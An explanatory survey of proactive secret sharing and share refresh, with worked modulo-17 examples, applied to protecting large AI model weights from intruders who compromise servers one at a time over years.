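# Proactive secret sharing and share refresh for protecting model weights against gradual server compromise

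## Secret sharing and the attacker who moves between servers (1979 to 1991)

Secret sharing stores a secret across several computers so that a small group of them holds no information about it. Each computer keeps one piece, called a share, and recovering the secret requires a set number of shares. In proactive secret sharing, the computers periodically replace all their shares with new ones for the same secret and delete the old ones. An intruder who copies one share before a replacement and another after it cannot combine the two to recover the secret.

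Cryptographers first wanted secret sharing for short secrets such as keys. A newer candidate is the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model. The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on weights over other parts of an AI system, largely because stealing them saves a thief the cost of training. That cost was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and RAND estimated that running it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words). The owner's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to that copy. RAND also noted that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. However, it found that most uses require the model to be online at all times,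 which makes it hard to isolate.

A company that serves a model for years can spread the weights over several servers so that a break-in at any one of them gives the attacker little of value. How much this helps depends on how the company divides the weights and how many break-ins accumulate over the years.

### Shamir's scheme

Secret sharing uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Modulo 17, the only numbers are 0 to 16, and 17 counts as 0, so 7 + 12 = 19 becomes 2 and 5 − 9 = −4 becomes 13. Because 17 is prime, division works too. For example, 3 × 6 = 18 becomes 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. The rules of ordinary algebra still hold, including the rule that two points determine a straight line.

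*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. Doing this with physical locks takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's solution gives each scientist one number.

Take n servers, and let t be the largest number of them that an intruder may hold without learning anything. To share a secret s, someone (the "dealer") picks a prime p larger than both s and n, draws t random coefficients between 0 and p − 1, and forms the polynomial

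f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜxᵗ (mod p).

Server 1 receives f(1), server 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which no server receives. Since t + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree t, any t + 1 servers can together work out f and compute f(0).

For example, suppose three servers share the secret 7, with t = 1 and arithmetic modulo 17. The dealer draws the random coefficient 3, so the polynomial is f(x) = 7 + 3x and the shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. If servers 1 and 2 pool their shares, they can see that the slope is 3 and subtract it from 10 to recover the secret, f(0) = 7. Servers 2 and 3 find the same slope and subtract it twice from 13, which also gives 7.

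An intruder on server 1 alone sees only the number 10, and knows that the secret plus the coefficient makes 10. If the secret were 0, the coefficient would be 10. A secret of 7 goes with a coefficient of 3, and a secret of 12 goes with 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets pairs with exactly one coefficient, and the dealer drew the coefficient at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. More computing power does not help the intruder, since the share contains nothing to compute from. (The clock arithmetic matters here. With ordinary non-negative whole numbers, the share 10 would give away that the secret is at most 10.)

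Shamir recommended n = 2t + 1 for guarding keys. The owner can then lose any t shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals t shares learns nothing about it. Our three servers follow this rule, with t = 1.

Shamir advised cutting long data into blocks and sharing each block separately. Each share is no larger than the data it hides, but not much smaller. A model shared this way needs a separate polynomial for every weight or small block of weights, and each server stores a set of shares about as large as the model.

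### Additive and replicated sharing

Additive sharing is simpler still. The dealer picks all the shares but one at random and chooses the last so that they add up to the secret. Modulo 17, the secret 7 might be split into 5, 11 and 8, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. An intruder with any two shares learns nothing about the secret, but the owner needs all three to recover it, so the secret is lost if any one server's share is lost. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for running models on private data, splits each value into two such shares, one for the user and one for the model's provider.

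Replicated sharing fixes this fragility by storing each number twice. *PrivLLMSwarm* (2025), a design for drone swarms directed by a language model, splits a value into three summands in the same way and gives each of three servers two of them. In our example, server 1 would hold 5 and 11, server 2 would hold 11 and 8, and server 3 would hold 8 and 5. Any two servers together have all the summands, but a single server lacks one, which could make the total any value. The tolerance is the same as in the Shamir example (t = 1, and the owner can lose one server), but replicated sharing takes twice the storage.

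Servers can also calculate with shares. Suppose a second secret, 4, has the polynomial 4 + 5x, which gives the shares 9, 14 and 2. The servers each add their own two shares, without revealing them, and get 2, 10 and 1. Those are points on the line 11 + 8x, whose value at zero is 11, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplying two shared secrets is harder. In *PrivLLMSwarm* it takes a round of messages between the servers and some random values prepared beforehand. Cryptographers call this kind of calculation multi-party computation (MPC). It is relevant to models because a model is mostly a very long series of additions and multiplications.

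### Three ways to divide a model

The most thorough arrangement splits every weight into shares and runs the model by MPC. After the initial split, the weights need never exist in readable form again. An intruder on one server finds random numbers and perhaps the model's architecture. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Mosformer*, built such a system for three servers. It hides the customer's input as well as the weights, and on a standard block of a transformer (the usual design of language models) it ran up to 5.3 times as fast as earlier systems with the same level of security. However, they tested it on BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), which are tiny next to a model whose weights fill terabytes. Li, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings*, used Shamir shares, which suit larger groups of servers, and cut the traffic between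 servers to between a sixth and a third of what the best earlier system needed. Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, report that running large language models by MPC still usually causes long delays, which they attribute to the steps that are not plain additions and multiplications.

Systems in this literature differ in what they hide. *FuseFSS* (2026) also runs a transformer on shares held by two servers, but it protects the customer's input and the intermediate results. It treats the weights as public unless it states otherwise, and in that setting it would not prevent weight theft.

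Encrypting the weights and sharing only the key, which is the use Shamir had in mind, takes much less storage. The encrypted weights can be kept anywhere, and each server holds a share of a key that is a few dozen bytes long. An intruder on one of these key servers gets one share, which is useless on its own. But the model needs decrypted weights to run. In Shamir's own example, a company signs its cheques digitally. A device reads the cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signing key for a moment, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A model that answers customers day and night, by contrast, keeps its weights decrypted the whole time, so an intruder on the machine that runs it can copy all of them without obtaining any key shares.

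The common answer is a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates part of the memory even from the machine's administrators. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is currently the only practical way to protect a large language model while it runs, which is a reasonable view given the delays that Zhao and Fang describe. However, the owner must then trust that the chip has no exploitable flaw, rather than trusting, as with MPC, that few servers are compromised at once.

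The remaining arrangement is to give each server some of the model's layers, unencrypted. Operators already divide large models between machines because of their size. Each machine holds a consecutive block of layers and passes its results to the next. This is not secret sharing, because an intruder on one server gets that server's weights unaltered, though not the rest of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies a volunteer network built this way, in which an attacker could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every block. The paper's defence is to keep changing the weights at the boundaries between blocks.

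### Why a fixed threshold wears out

The three servers in the earlier example hold the shares 10, 13 and 16. In March an intruder breaks into server 1 and copies the 10. The operator notices and cleans the machine, but the intruder still has the copy. In November the same intruder breaks into server 3 and copies the 16. The two shares are 6 apart over two steps, so the line climbs by 3 each step, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. The intruder can work this out without ever controlling more than one server at a time, even though the operator dealt with each intrusion.

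Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues write in *Proactive secret sharing* that a threshold scheme is secure only if the adversary stays below the threshold throughout the secret's lifetime. They warn that this protection may not be enough for a secret that is both long-lived and sensitive.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three servers has a 5% chance of being broken into each year, independently of the others. The chance that intruders have broken into at least two of them is about 0.7% after one year, 13% after five years and 35% after ten. Real servers tend to run the same software, so one flaw may expose several of them, and the real chances could well be higher.

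A model divided by layers becomes more vulnerable over time in the same way. Long and colleagues estimate the risk from an attacker who controls a fraction q of the machines in a network that keeps R copies of each of S blocks and assigns machines to blocks at random. After T time steps, the chance that the attacker has held every block is roughly (qRT)^S. With one machine in a thousand under the attacker's control, ten copies and eight blocks, that chance is one in a hundred million after 10 steps and one in 256 after 50. Near 100 steps, the attack can be expected to succeed, even though the attacker still controls the same fraction of machines.

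Raising the threshold delays a thief but increases the risk of losing the secret, because the owner also needs more shares to reconstruct it. Once n − t servers have failed, nobody can recover the secret.

In 1979, Shamir had already included in a list of his scheme's useful properties that one can issue new pieces without changing the secret, by choosing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. Doing this often would "greatly enhance security", because stolen pieces can be used together only if they come from the same version of the polynomial. He gave this a few lines and did not discuss who would choose the new polynomial. A dealer who knows the secret can do it easily, but then the whole secret has to be in one place at every change, where an intruder could steal it.

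### The attacker of 1991

In *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) formally modeled an attacker who moves between machines. They had in mind computer viruses and worms, which spread from machine to machine while administrators clean up behind them. Earlier work on secure distributed computing had assumed that the attacker could corrupt only a limited set of machines over the entire life of a protocol, but Ostrovsky and Yung allowed that set to change as the protocol ran.

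In their model the attacker has t pebbles and, at the start of every round, puts them on any t of the n machines. A pebble gives the attacker access to everything in the machine's memory and complete control over what it does, so the machine may stop working, flood the network or send false values. When the attacker moves a pebble to another machine, the one it leaves restarts from a clean copy of its program in read-only memory. Over the life of the system the pebbles may visit every machine repeatedly. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, 2013) describes the model as limiting the rate of corruption relative to the rate of restarts, but not the total number of machines the attacker corrupts.

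In this model, a restarted machine needs a fresh supply of random numbers, because the attacker has read the old ones and could otherwise use them to predict every supposedly random choice the machine goes on to make. Lifting a pebble represents somebody detecting the intrusion, so the attacker decides where detection happens. The attacker may also leave a pebble in place for good, which represents an intruder whom nobody ever finds and permanently takes up one of the t places.

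Under these rules the machines can keep a secret indefinitely, provided that they refresh it constantly. Ostrovsky and Yung's scheme divides each share again among all the machines, so that not even its nominal holder can read it. The machines then jointly re-randomise these fragments over and over and erase the old ones. Ostrovsky and Yung point out that no protection against such an attacker is possible without erasure. Even a short pause in refreshing would let the attacker collect enough fragments to recover the secret.

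Their guarantee requires no unproven cryptographic assumptions and holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the result was far from a usable system. The paper is an extended abstract that only outlines its proofs. It shows that the method tolerates some constant fraction of corrupted machines, without stating which, and that the extra work grows no faster than a polynomial. One reason the fraction has to be small is that re-randomising takes several rounds, and the pebbles can move in each round. If it takes four rounds, an attacker with t pebbles can see the fragments on up to 4t machines before it ends, and the degree of the polynomial used to share the secret has to allow for that.

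Later papers simplified this by counting in epochs instead of rounds. *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, by Falk, Noble and Rabin, defines an epoch as a refresh, in which the servers replace their shares, followed by a period in which they hold and use the new ones. The attacker, now known as a mobile adversary, may corrupt at most t servers per epoch and may pick a new set in the next. A server corrupted during a refresh counts towards both the previous epoch and the new one, because the attacker may see both its old share and its new one.

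Falk and colleagues also explain why most research since then has dealt with storing secrets rather than computing on them. If each round of an MPC protocol fits within a single epoch, the mobile adversary is no different during that round from an ordinary one who stays on the same servers. A method for refreshing shares therefore extends to any computation on those shares. If the servers hold every weight of a model in shares, they can keep refreshing those shares while the model is in service.

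The security guarantee holds only if the attacker compromises at most t servers per epoch. Ostrovsky and Yung defended this assumption with a study of how viruses spread, in which the number of infected machines grew exponentially at first and then levelled off at some fraction of the network. This is fair evidence about viruses, but weaker evidence about a spy who targets the servers holding a particular model, attacks them in order and tries to avoid detection.

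### Learning the secret and destroying it

An attacker may want to learn a secret or to corrupt it, and protecting against each requires a separate guarantee. Falk and colleagues define privacy as the guarantee that the attacker gains no advantage in guessing the secret. Robustness is the guarantee that the attacker cannot make the servers reconstruct a different value from the one the dealer shared. A scheme can have one without the other. Additive sharing among n servers keeps the secret private even if the attacker compromises n − 1 of them, but it has no robustness. Storing a full copy on every server is very robust but provides no privacy.

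How much robustness matters depends on how compromised servers behave. A semi-honest server follows the protocol while an intruder reads its data. The intruder cannot alter the shares, so only privacy is at risk. A malicious server may send anything. In the running example, suppose server 2 reports 14 when its share is 13. Servers 1 and 2 together now get the secret 6, servers 2 and 3 get 10, and servers 1 and 3 get the correct 7. The three shares 10, 14 and 16 do not lie on a line, so at least one must be false, but they are not enough to identify which. A fourth server's share would identify it. That share would be f(4) = 19, or 2 modulo 17, and the only line through three of the four points is the true one. The alternative to extra servers is verifiable secret sharing, which lets recipients check that the shares they receive are consistent with one another.

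Ostrovsky and Yung assumed malicious corruption from the start. Systems for running models on shares have mostly assumed semi-honest corruption, as Cheng and colleagues point out, because guarding against false messages adds a lot of work to steps that are already slow. The weaker assumption has some basis for weight theft, since a thief has good reason to leave the servers running normally. RAND's study also covered only theft, not tampering or loss of service. But an intruder with full control of a server can start sending false values at any time, including during a refresh, when a bad value could spoil the new shares of servers the intruder never touched.

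## Refreshing shares by adding zero (1995)

Shamir advised changing the polynomial from time to time but did not say who would draw the new one. In 1995, Herzberg and colleagues had the servers draw it jointly, so the secret never had to be in one place after the initial sharing. They had in mind secrets that an owner cannot easily replace, such as certification keys, medical records and the formula for Coca-Cola. Trained weights are also hard to replace, since doing so means training another model. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If the servers refresh their shares every week, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into t + 1 of them.

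The method simplifies Ostrovsky and Yung's. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot break standard encryption and signatures, so their method does not protect against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In return, it tolerates any number of compromised servers below half.

### The refresh step

At the start of each epoch, every server draws t random coefficients and forms a polynomial with no constant term. For server i this is

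δᵢ(x) = b₁x + b₂x² + … + bₜxᵗ (mod p).

Server i's polynomial δᵢ is 0 at x = 0, so its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are Shamir shares of zero. Server i privately sends δᵢ(j) to each other server j and keeps δᵢ(i). Each server then adds the value it kept and the values it received to its old share to get its new share, and erases everything else.

The refresh doesn't change the secret, because adding shares adds their underlying polynomials. If the old polynomial is f, the new one is f + δ₁ + … + δₙ. Each δᵢ is zero at x = 0, so the new polynomial's value there is still the secret.

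In the running example, three servers share the secret 7 through the polynomial 7 + 3x, modulo 17. Suppose server 1 draws the zero polynomial 2x, server 2 draws 5x and server 3 draws 4x.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Value from server 1 (2x) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value from server 2 (5x) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Value from server 3 (4x) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| New share (column total, modulo 17) | 4 | 1 | 15 |

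The three zero polynomials add up to 11x, so the new polynomial is 7 + 14x. Any two of the new shares still give 7. For instance, servers 1 and 2 now hold 4 and 1. They compute the slope as 1 − 4 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17, and the secret as 4 − 14 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. No server learned the secret or another server's share during the refresh.

### Why shares from different epochs do not fit together

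Suppose an intruder copied the share 10 from server 1 before the refresh and copies the share 1 from server 2 afterwards. The line through these two points has slope 1 − 10 = −9, which is 8 modulo 17, so the intruder computes its value at zero as 10 − 8 = 2, while the secret is 7.

A wrong answer could still be a clue, so it remains to show that the two numbers contain no information about the secret at all. Call the secret s, the old slope a, and the slope that the refresh added d. The intruder knows two equations modulo 17:

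s + a = 10 and s + 2(a + d) = 1.

For any guess at s, the old share determines a, and the new share then determines d. The shares are consistent with the true secret, 7, if a = 3 and d = 11, but also with 0 if a = 10 and d = 16, and with 12 if a = 15 and d = 5. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one pair of slopes. Since the dealer drew a at random and the servers drew d at random, every pair is equally likely, and so is every secret.

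The same argument works for any t. Suppose the intruder holds t shares from the old epoch and t from the new one, and take any candidate secret. The candidate and the t old shares make t + 1 points, which fit exactly one old polynomial, and the candidate and the t new shares likewise fit exactly one new polynomial. Both polynomials have the same value at zero, so their difference is zero there, which makes it a possible outcome of the refresh. These outcomes are all equally likely if at least one server drew its coefficients honestly. The intruder's shares are therefore equally likely whichever candidate is the real secret, and further epochs do not change this. No amount of computing power would help, as long as the intruder saw nothing of the refresh itself.

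### Intruders who are present during the refresh

An intruder on a server during the refresh sees the values that arrive there, and these can be enough to update an old stolen share.

Suppose the intruder copies the 16 from server 3 and leaves, then breaks into server 1 some days later, during the refresh. The updates for server 1 add up to 2 + 5 + 4 = 11. With t = 1, the combined zero polynomial is a line through zero, so a value of 11 at x = 1 means it is 11x. The update for server 3 must therefore be 33, which is 16 modulo 17, and its new share must be 16 + 16 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17. The intruder now has the new shares of servers 1 and 3, 4 and 15, which together give the secret, 7.

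Nikov and Nikova (2005), in *On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes*, describe this attack for any t. The attacker only has to read data, not alter it. An attacker on t servers sees t values of the combined zero polynomial and knows that its value at zero is 0, which gives the t + 1 points needed to work out the whole polynomial. A single share stolen from another server in the previous epoch then gives the attacker enough shares to recover the secret.

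Nikov and Nikova present this as an attack on a model in which a server compromised during a refresh counts towards only one of the two adjacent epochs. The 1995 scheme and several of its successors fail under that rule. The attack works, with slight changes, whether the refresh belongs to the end of the old epoch or the start of the new one.

The scheme in the 1995 paper itself is not vulnerable, because Herzberg and colleagues count such a server as compromised in both epochs. In the example, server 1 is then the one compromised server allowed in each epoch, and the theft from server 3 puts the old epoch over the limit. Within the limit, the privacy argument still holds. If the intruder watched a server throughout, its new share gives the intruder no new information, because it equals the old share plus an update the intruder has already seen.

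With weekly refreshes, an intruder who controls one server through a refresh can combine its share with shares stolen at any time in the week before or the week after. The number of compromised servers therefore has to stay within the limit t for up to two weeks around that break-in, instead of one.

### Catching servers that cheat

A malicious server that breaks the protocol can destroy the secret without learning it. If server 2 used 1 + 5x instead of 5x, it would send out 6, 11 and 16, and the new polynomial would be 8 + 14x. The servers would then erase their old shares and keep shares of 8 instead of 7. The other servers would not notice, because the number each one receives from server 2 looks random whether the constant term is 0 or 1.

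Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with commitments, public values that tie a server to its coefficients without openly revealing them. They use a verifiable secret sharing scheme that Paul Feldman had published in 1987. It needs a second prime P, chosen so that p divides P − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo P repeat after exactly p steps. For p = 17, one can take P = 103 and g = 8. A server that has drawn the coefficients b₁ to bₜ publishes

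C₁ = g^b₁, C₂ = g^b₂, …, Cₜ = g^bₜ (mod P).

Server j, on receiving a value u, checks that

g^u = C₁^j · C₂^(j²) · … · Cₜ^(jᵗ) (mod P).

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to the value server j should have received. The product has no factor for a constant term, so only a polynomial with a constant term of zero can pass the check.

In the example, server 2 draws the polynomial 5x and publishes 8⁵ = 14 (modulo 103). Server 3 receives 15 and checks that 8¹⁵ equals 14³. Both are 66. If server 2 had used 1 + 5x but still published 14, server 1 would have received 6 and rejected it, because 8⁶ is 9. Server 2 could publish 9 to pass server 1's check, but server 3 would then reject its value of 16, because 8¹⁶ is 13 and 9³ is 8.

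With numbers this small, anyone can recover the 5 from the 14 by trying all the powers of 8. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to do it on an ordinary computer. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and relying on its difficulty adds an assumption about computing power to a scheme that otherwise did not need one.

When a check fails, all the honest servers must agree on which server is at fault. Each server encrypts the values it is sending for their recipients, broadcasts them with its commitments, and signs the whole message. Some faults are obvious to everyone, such as a missing message, a wrong epoch number or two conflicting messages signed by the same server. A bad value is harder to prove, because only its recipient can read it, and a malicious recipient could make up a complaint. The accused server therefore publishes the value it sent, along with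 any random numbers it used to encrypt it. Every server can then repeat the encryption, compare the result with the original broadcast and run the check on the value. If the encryption matches and the value passes, they mark the accuser as bad. Otherwise, they mark the accused as bad. An honest server reveals nothing new to the false accuser by defending itself, because the accuser already knew the value.

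The servers then add up only the contributions from servers they have not marked as bad. Leaving some out does no harm, because the remaining polynomials still add up to zero at x = 0. The servers also alert the operator, who is expected to restart the offending machine from clean software. The scheme assumes a common clock and a broadcast channel on which an intruder can read and send messages but cannot block or change those of other servers.

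### Why a majority must be honest

Herzberg and colleagues require the number of servers, n, to be at least 2t + 1, so that if t servers refuse to cooperate, at least t + 1 remain to recover the secret.

Each server keeps a public list containing g raised to every server's current share, and updates the list from the commitments at each refresh. An intruder may have altered the list on some servers, so the servers use the version that most of them hold. The list also lets them detect a false share without needing a fourth server. If server 2 reports 14 when its original share was 13, the others compare 8¹⁴ = 34 with the recorded 8¹³ = 30 and reject the report.

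Anyone can also combine the entries in the same list to compute g^s, where s is the secret. This usually does no harm when the secret is a signing key, but it could be serious for model weights. If a polynomial hides a single 16-bit weight, there are only 65,536 possible values, and an intruder on one server could try them all against g^s in moments. Herzberg and colleagues knew that g^s leaks partial information and offered two remedies. The owner can first encode the secret into a longer string, or use a scheme by Torben Pedersen whose commitments reveal nothing about the secret, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power.

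Other researchers tried to avoid relying on the discrete logarithm. Verifiable sharing with no computational assumption requires n to be at least 3t + 1. Nikov and Nikova recount that the first proactive scheme of this type, by Stinson and Wei, contained a mistake. Each server published part of its zero polynomial so that everyone could check that the constant term was zero, but anyone could use the published part to calculate how the essential component of every share would change. D'Arco and Stinson later pointed out that a thief could therefore update an old share, which defeated the purpose of the refresh. In the running example, this would be like announcing that the combined update is 11x. Anyone with the old share 10 could then add 11 and get the new share, 4.

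### Restoring a lost share

A server may lose its share in a crash, or an intruder may alter it. Without repairs, an attacker could ruin shares gradually, just as a thief could steal them gradually, until too few were left to recover the secret.

Before each refresh, every server broadcasts its copy of the public list. If a server's entry for its own share differs from the majority's, that server needs a new copy of its share. The share is replaced before the refresh because adding a correct update to a wrong share would produce another wrong share.

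The other servers' shares are enough to reconstruct the missing share, but sending them directly to the server that lost it would let that server compute the secret. The other servers therefore mask their shares before sending them, using random polynomials that are zero at the position of the missing share rather than at x = 0.

Suppose server 3 has lost its share, 15, from the polynomial 7 + 14x. Server 1 draws the line 2(x − 3) and server 2 draws 4(x − 3), both of which are zero at x = 3. They exchange values and add them, so server 1 has the value of 6(x − 3) at x = 1, which is −12, or 5 modulo 17, and server 2 has its value at x = 2, which is −6, or 11. Server 1 adds 5 to its share of 4 and sends server 3 the sum, 9. Server 2 adds 11 to its share of 1 and sends 12. Server 3 finds the line through these points, 6 + 3x, and evaluates it at x = 3 to recover 15. At x = 0 the line gives 6,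 which is unrelated to the secret, so server 3 learns only its own share. The helpers do not learn the share they have restored.

This version works if the helpers are semi-honest. Against malicious helpers, the servers add commitments and checks like those used in the refresh.

### Resharing as an alternative

Falk and colleagues trace another way of refreshing shares to Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2002). Each server splits its own share with a fresh random polynomial and sends one piece to every server. Each server then multiplies the pieces it receives by the fixed coefficients that would reconstruct the secret from the old shares, and adds the results to get a new share of the original secret.

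When the servers add zero, each new share is the old one plus an update, so a server without a correct share has to recover it first. In resharing, the new share consists entirely of pieces sent by others, so a server that lost its share or never had one can still receive a new one. But the servers must verify that each server split its true share, which takes more than showing that a constant term is zero. They must also agree on exactly whose pieces to combine, because the multipliers depend on it.

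Cachin and colleagues' 2002 protocol is designed for asynchronous networks, where messages can be delayed for any length of time and no server can tell a slow machine from a silent one. This requires more servers and much more traffic. In a comparison by Falk and colleagues, the 1995 protocol needs n = 2t + 1 servers, and each server sends an amount of data per refresh that grows in proportion to n. The 2002 protocol needs n = 3t + 1 servers, and the data each one sends grows with the cube of n. Much of this difference comes from the asynchronous network rather than from resharing.

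Resharing protocols can also be insecure if they publish too much. Nikov and Nikova broke two that make no computational assumptions, using a variant of the attack on Stinson and Wei's scheme.

### Use in current schemes

Adding zero is still the usual way to refresh the shares of a signing key. In threshold signing, several servers hold shares of the key and produce a signature together without assembling the key. The key is short, and the public key that others use to verify signatures should stay the same for years, so the owner has good reason to change the shares without changing the secret key.

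Chen and Lindell's 2024 paper *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* gives a refresh protocol. Both worked at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where a signing key can control large sums. A group of t + 1 servers deals sharings of zero, and everyone adds what they receive to their shares. Since at most t servers are compromised, at least one dealer is honest. Each dealer publishes a commitment to its constant term, and the others check that it is the commitment to zero, the counterpart of g⁰ = 1. The value g^s, whose disclosure worried Herzberg and colleagues, is the public key here. Chen and Lindell consider disclosing it an advantage because it ties the shares to the right key.

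They do not require an honest majority. If reconstructing the key takes all the shares, an attacker who compromises all but one of the servers still cannot learn it. In exchange, they do not guarantee that a refresh will finish. They have no procedure for resolving complaints, and a server that finds a fault stops. A malicious server can therefore block a refresh, but the others will notice. This matters to an operator worried about slow theft, because the old shares stay in use until a refresh succeeds.

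Chen and Lindell also prove that a compromised server gains nothing by waiting to see its new shares from the honest servers before choosing its own zero polynomial. Adding a polynomial the attacker knows to a random one it doesn't know reveals nothing about the random one. But they require every dealer to prove that it knows the coefficients behind its commitments, a step they say simple implementations sometimes omit.

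Some participants may be people with phones or laptops, so the protocol needs only two rounds of messages, and people can join each round at different times. Refreshes have to happen regularly, so there is a version for them in which a participant with a phone or laptop sends just one message. This version relies on a few machines that are always online, at least one of which must be honest.

Newer designs aim to withstand quantum computers, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem. Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, includes a share refresh protocol in a threshold version of ML-DSA, a signature standard that the US standards institute NIST adopted for this reason. Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, credit the 1995 paper with the idea of adding zero and apply it almost unchanged to a different type of key, which servers use to compute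 a function of a client's private input without seeing the input. The commitments can use lattice-based cryptography instead of discrete logarithms. The dealers publish no commitment for the constant term, so a polynomial with a nonzero constant term fails the check.

The 1995 paper relies on a common clock to coordinate the change to new shares. Sharma and Srivastava give this problem more attention, because honest servers, like a thief, cannot recover the key by combining shares from different epochs. If server 1 still uses the old 10 while server 2 uses the new 1, they too will get 2 instead of the key. In *PIVOT*, the servers first agree on the new commitments and keep answering requests with their old shares. A server switches to its new share only after t + 1 servers have confirmed that they are ready, and it rejects any request tied to a different epoch. It erases the old share last,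 because the key could be lost if the switch failed after the old shares were gone.

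## Deleting old shares and restoring clean servers (1994 to 2026)

Share refresh works only if each server can erase its old share, return to clean software after a break-in, and set up new keys that a past intruder does not hold. Papers on refresh often assume all three in a few sentences, but each takes work on real machines. If any one fails, an intruder can go back to collecting shares one at a time.

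### What a server has to erase

In the running example, a refresh changed the shares of the secret 7 from 10, 13 and 16 to 4, 1 and 15. Suppose the servers refresh every week but never delete old shares. An intruder who breaks into server 1 this year and server 3 five years later, after 260 refreshes, still finds the original shares 10 and 16 and can compute the secret from them.

A server must delete the updates and its old decryption keys along with its old share. Server 1's updates added up to 11, so an intruder who finds its new share, 4, and a log of the updates can recover the old share by subtracting 11 from 4, which gives −7, or 10 modulo 17. An intruder who recorded the encrypted updates as they passed between servers can do the same with the old decryption keys.

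Falk and colleagues set out an order for the deletions. A server restarts, sets up its keys, sends its messages and erases its old share. It receives the messages that make up its new share only after that, so it never holds both shares at once. At the end it erases the keys. This order suits resharing, but a server that refreshes by adding shares of zero has to keep its old share until the updates arrive. Deleting early also requires a network that delivers every message on time.

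In *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins* (2000), Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg warn that one server's failure to erase may compromise the security of all the servers. The other servers cannot easily check for this, because a server that has kept a copy can behave exactly like one that has not.

### Where copies of a large share survive

Canetti and colleagues note that a program must overwrite a secret, not just release the memory that held it. On magnetic media, even overwriting may fail once the data has been there for more than a few seconds. The operating system must also not make automatic backups. This is manageable for a short key, which can stay in memory and never be written to disk, but a share of a large model's weights takes up terabytes and normally has to sit on storage designed to avoid losing data.

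When software overwrites data on a solid-state drive, the drive writes the new data to a different area of flash memory, marks the old area as free and clears it later. The drive also has spare flash that the operating system cannot address. An old share can therefore survive being overwritten. An intruder with only ordinary remote access usually can't read this leftover data, so it matters more when somebody steals or resells the drive, or takes control of its firmware.

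Snapshots are a more immediate danger. A snapshot preserves a disk's contents at one moment by keeping the old blocks when new ones are written. An operator who takes snapshots nightly and refreshes the shares weekly is deliberately storing old shares, and an intruder with administrator rights can open them with an ordinary command.

Backups also keep old shares on other machines. If one backup system holds the shares of several servers, a single break-in there can yield t + 1 shares from the same epoch, and splitting the model then gives no protection. Storage clusters also keep duplicate copies, called replicas, in case a disk fails. Each replica must be deleted separately, and a machine that was offline during the deletion may come back with its copy intact. Canetti and colleagues allow an old share to be kept if a later intruder can't reach it, so offline backup tapes may be acceptable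 if the owner is worried only about break-ins over the network.

Servers that run the model on shares also load the shares into the memory of graphics processors or other accelerators. This memory loses its contents without power, but releasing it does not always clear it, so a later program may be able to read what is left. A crash can also cause the system to write memory to disk.

### Destroying a key instead of the data

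The practical way to erase a share of several terabytes is to encrypt it beforehand. In each epoch, the server draws a new random 32-byte key, writes its share to disk only in encrypted form, and later destroys the key. Destroying the key makes every snapshot, replica and leftover block of that share unreadable at once, including copies the operator has forgotten about.

This works only if no copy of the key survives. Key-management systems often make backups, and software can rederive any key it derived from a permanent master key. Encryption on disk does not protect a share that a crash dumped from memory in readable form. The old shares are also now only as safe as the cipher, which an attacker with unlimited computing power could break, although Shamir's scheme itself hides the secret even from such an attacker.

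Encrypting a share also removes some of the protection that comes from its size. RAND noted that the size of a model's weights makes copying them easier to notice. An intruder who has two minutes on a server can't copy a terabyte share but can easily copy its key, and may then fetch the encrypted share from a poorly guarded backup a year later. In the formal model this makes no difference, because the server counts as compromised from the moment the intruder reads the key.

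### Refreshing without erasure

Because erasure is hard to ensure, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) asked in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* whether servers could do without it. Ostrovsky and Yung had already pointed out that this is impossible on ordinary computers. A server that erases nothing still has its share from the first epoch, so an intruder who takes t servers in the first epoch and one more in the second can read the first epoch's shares from all t + 1.

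Cojocaru and colleagues show that the task becomes possible if the servers have quantum computers, even if they exchange only ordinary data. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a server can lose something for good without deleting any records. One of their tools is the one-shot signature, whose signing key is a quantum state that can sign only one message. Another is extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a stated problem can open it, and guarantees that anyone who can open it has a solution. With a further variant of this encryption, the servers could also use the secret without reconstructing it.

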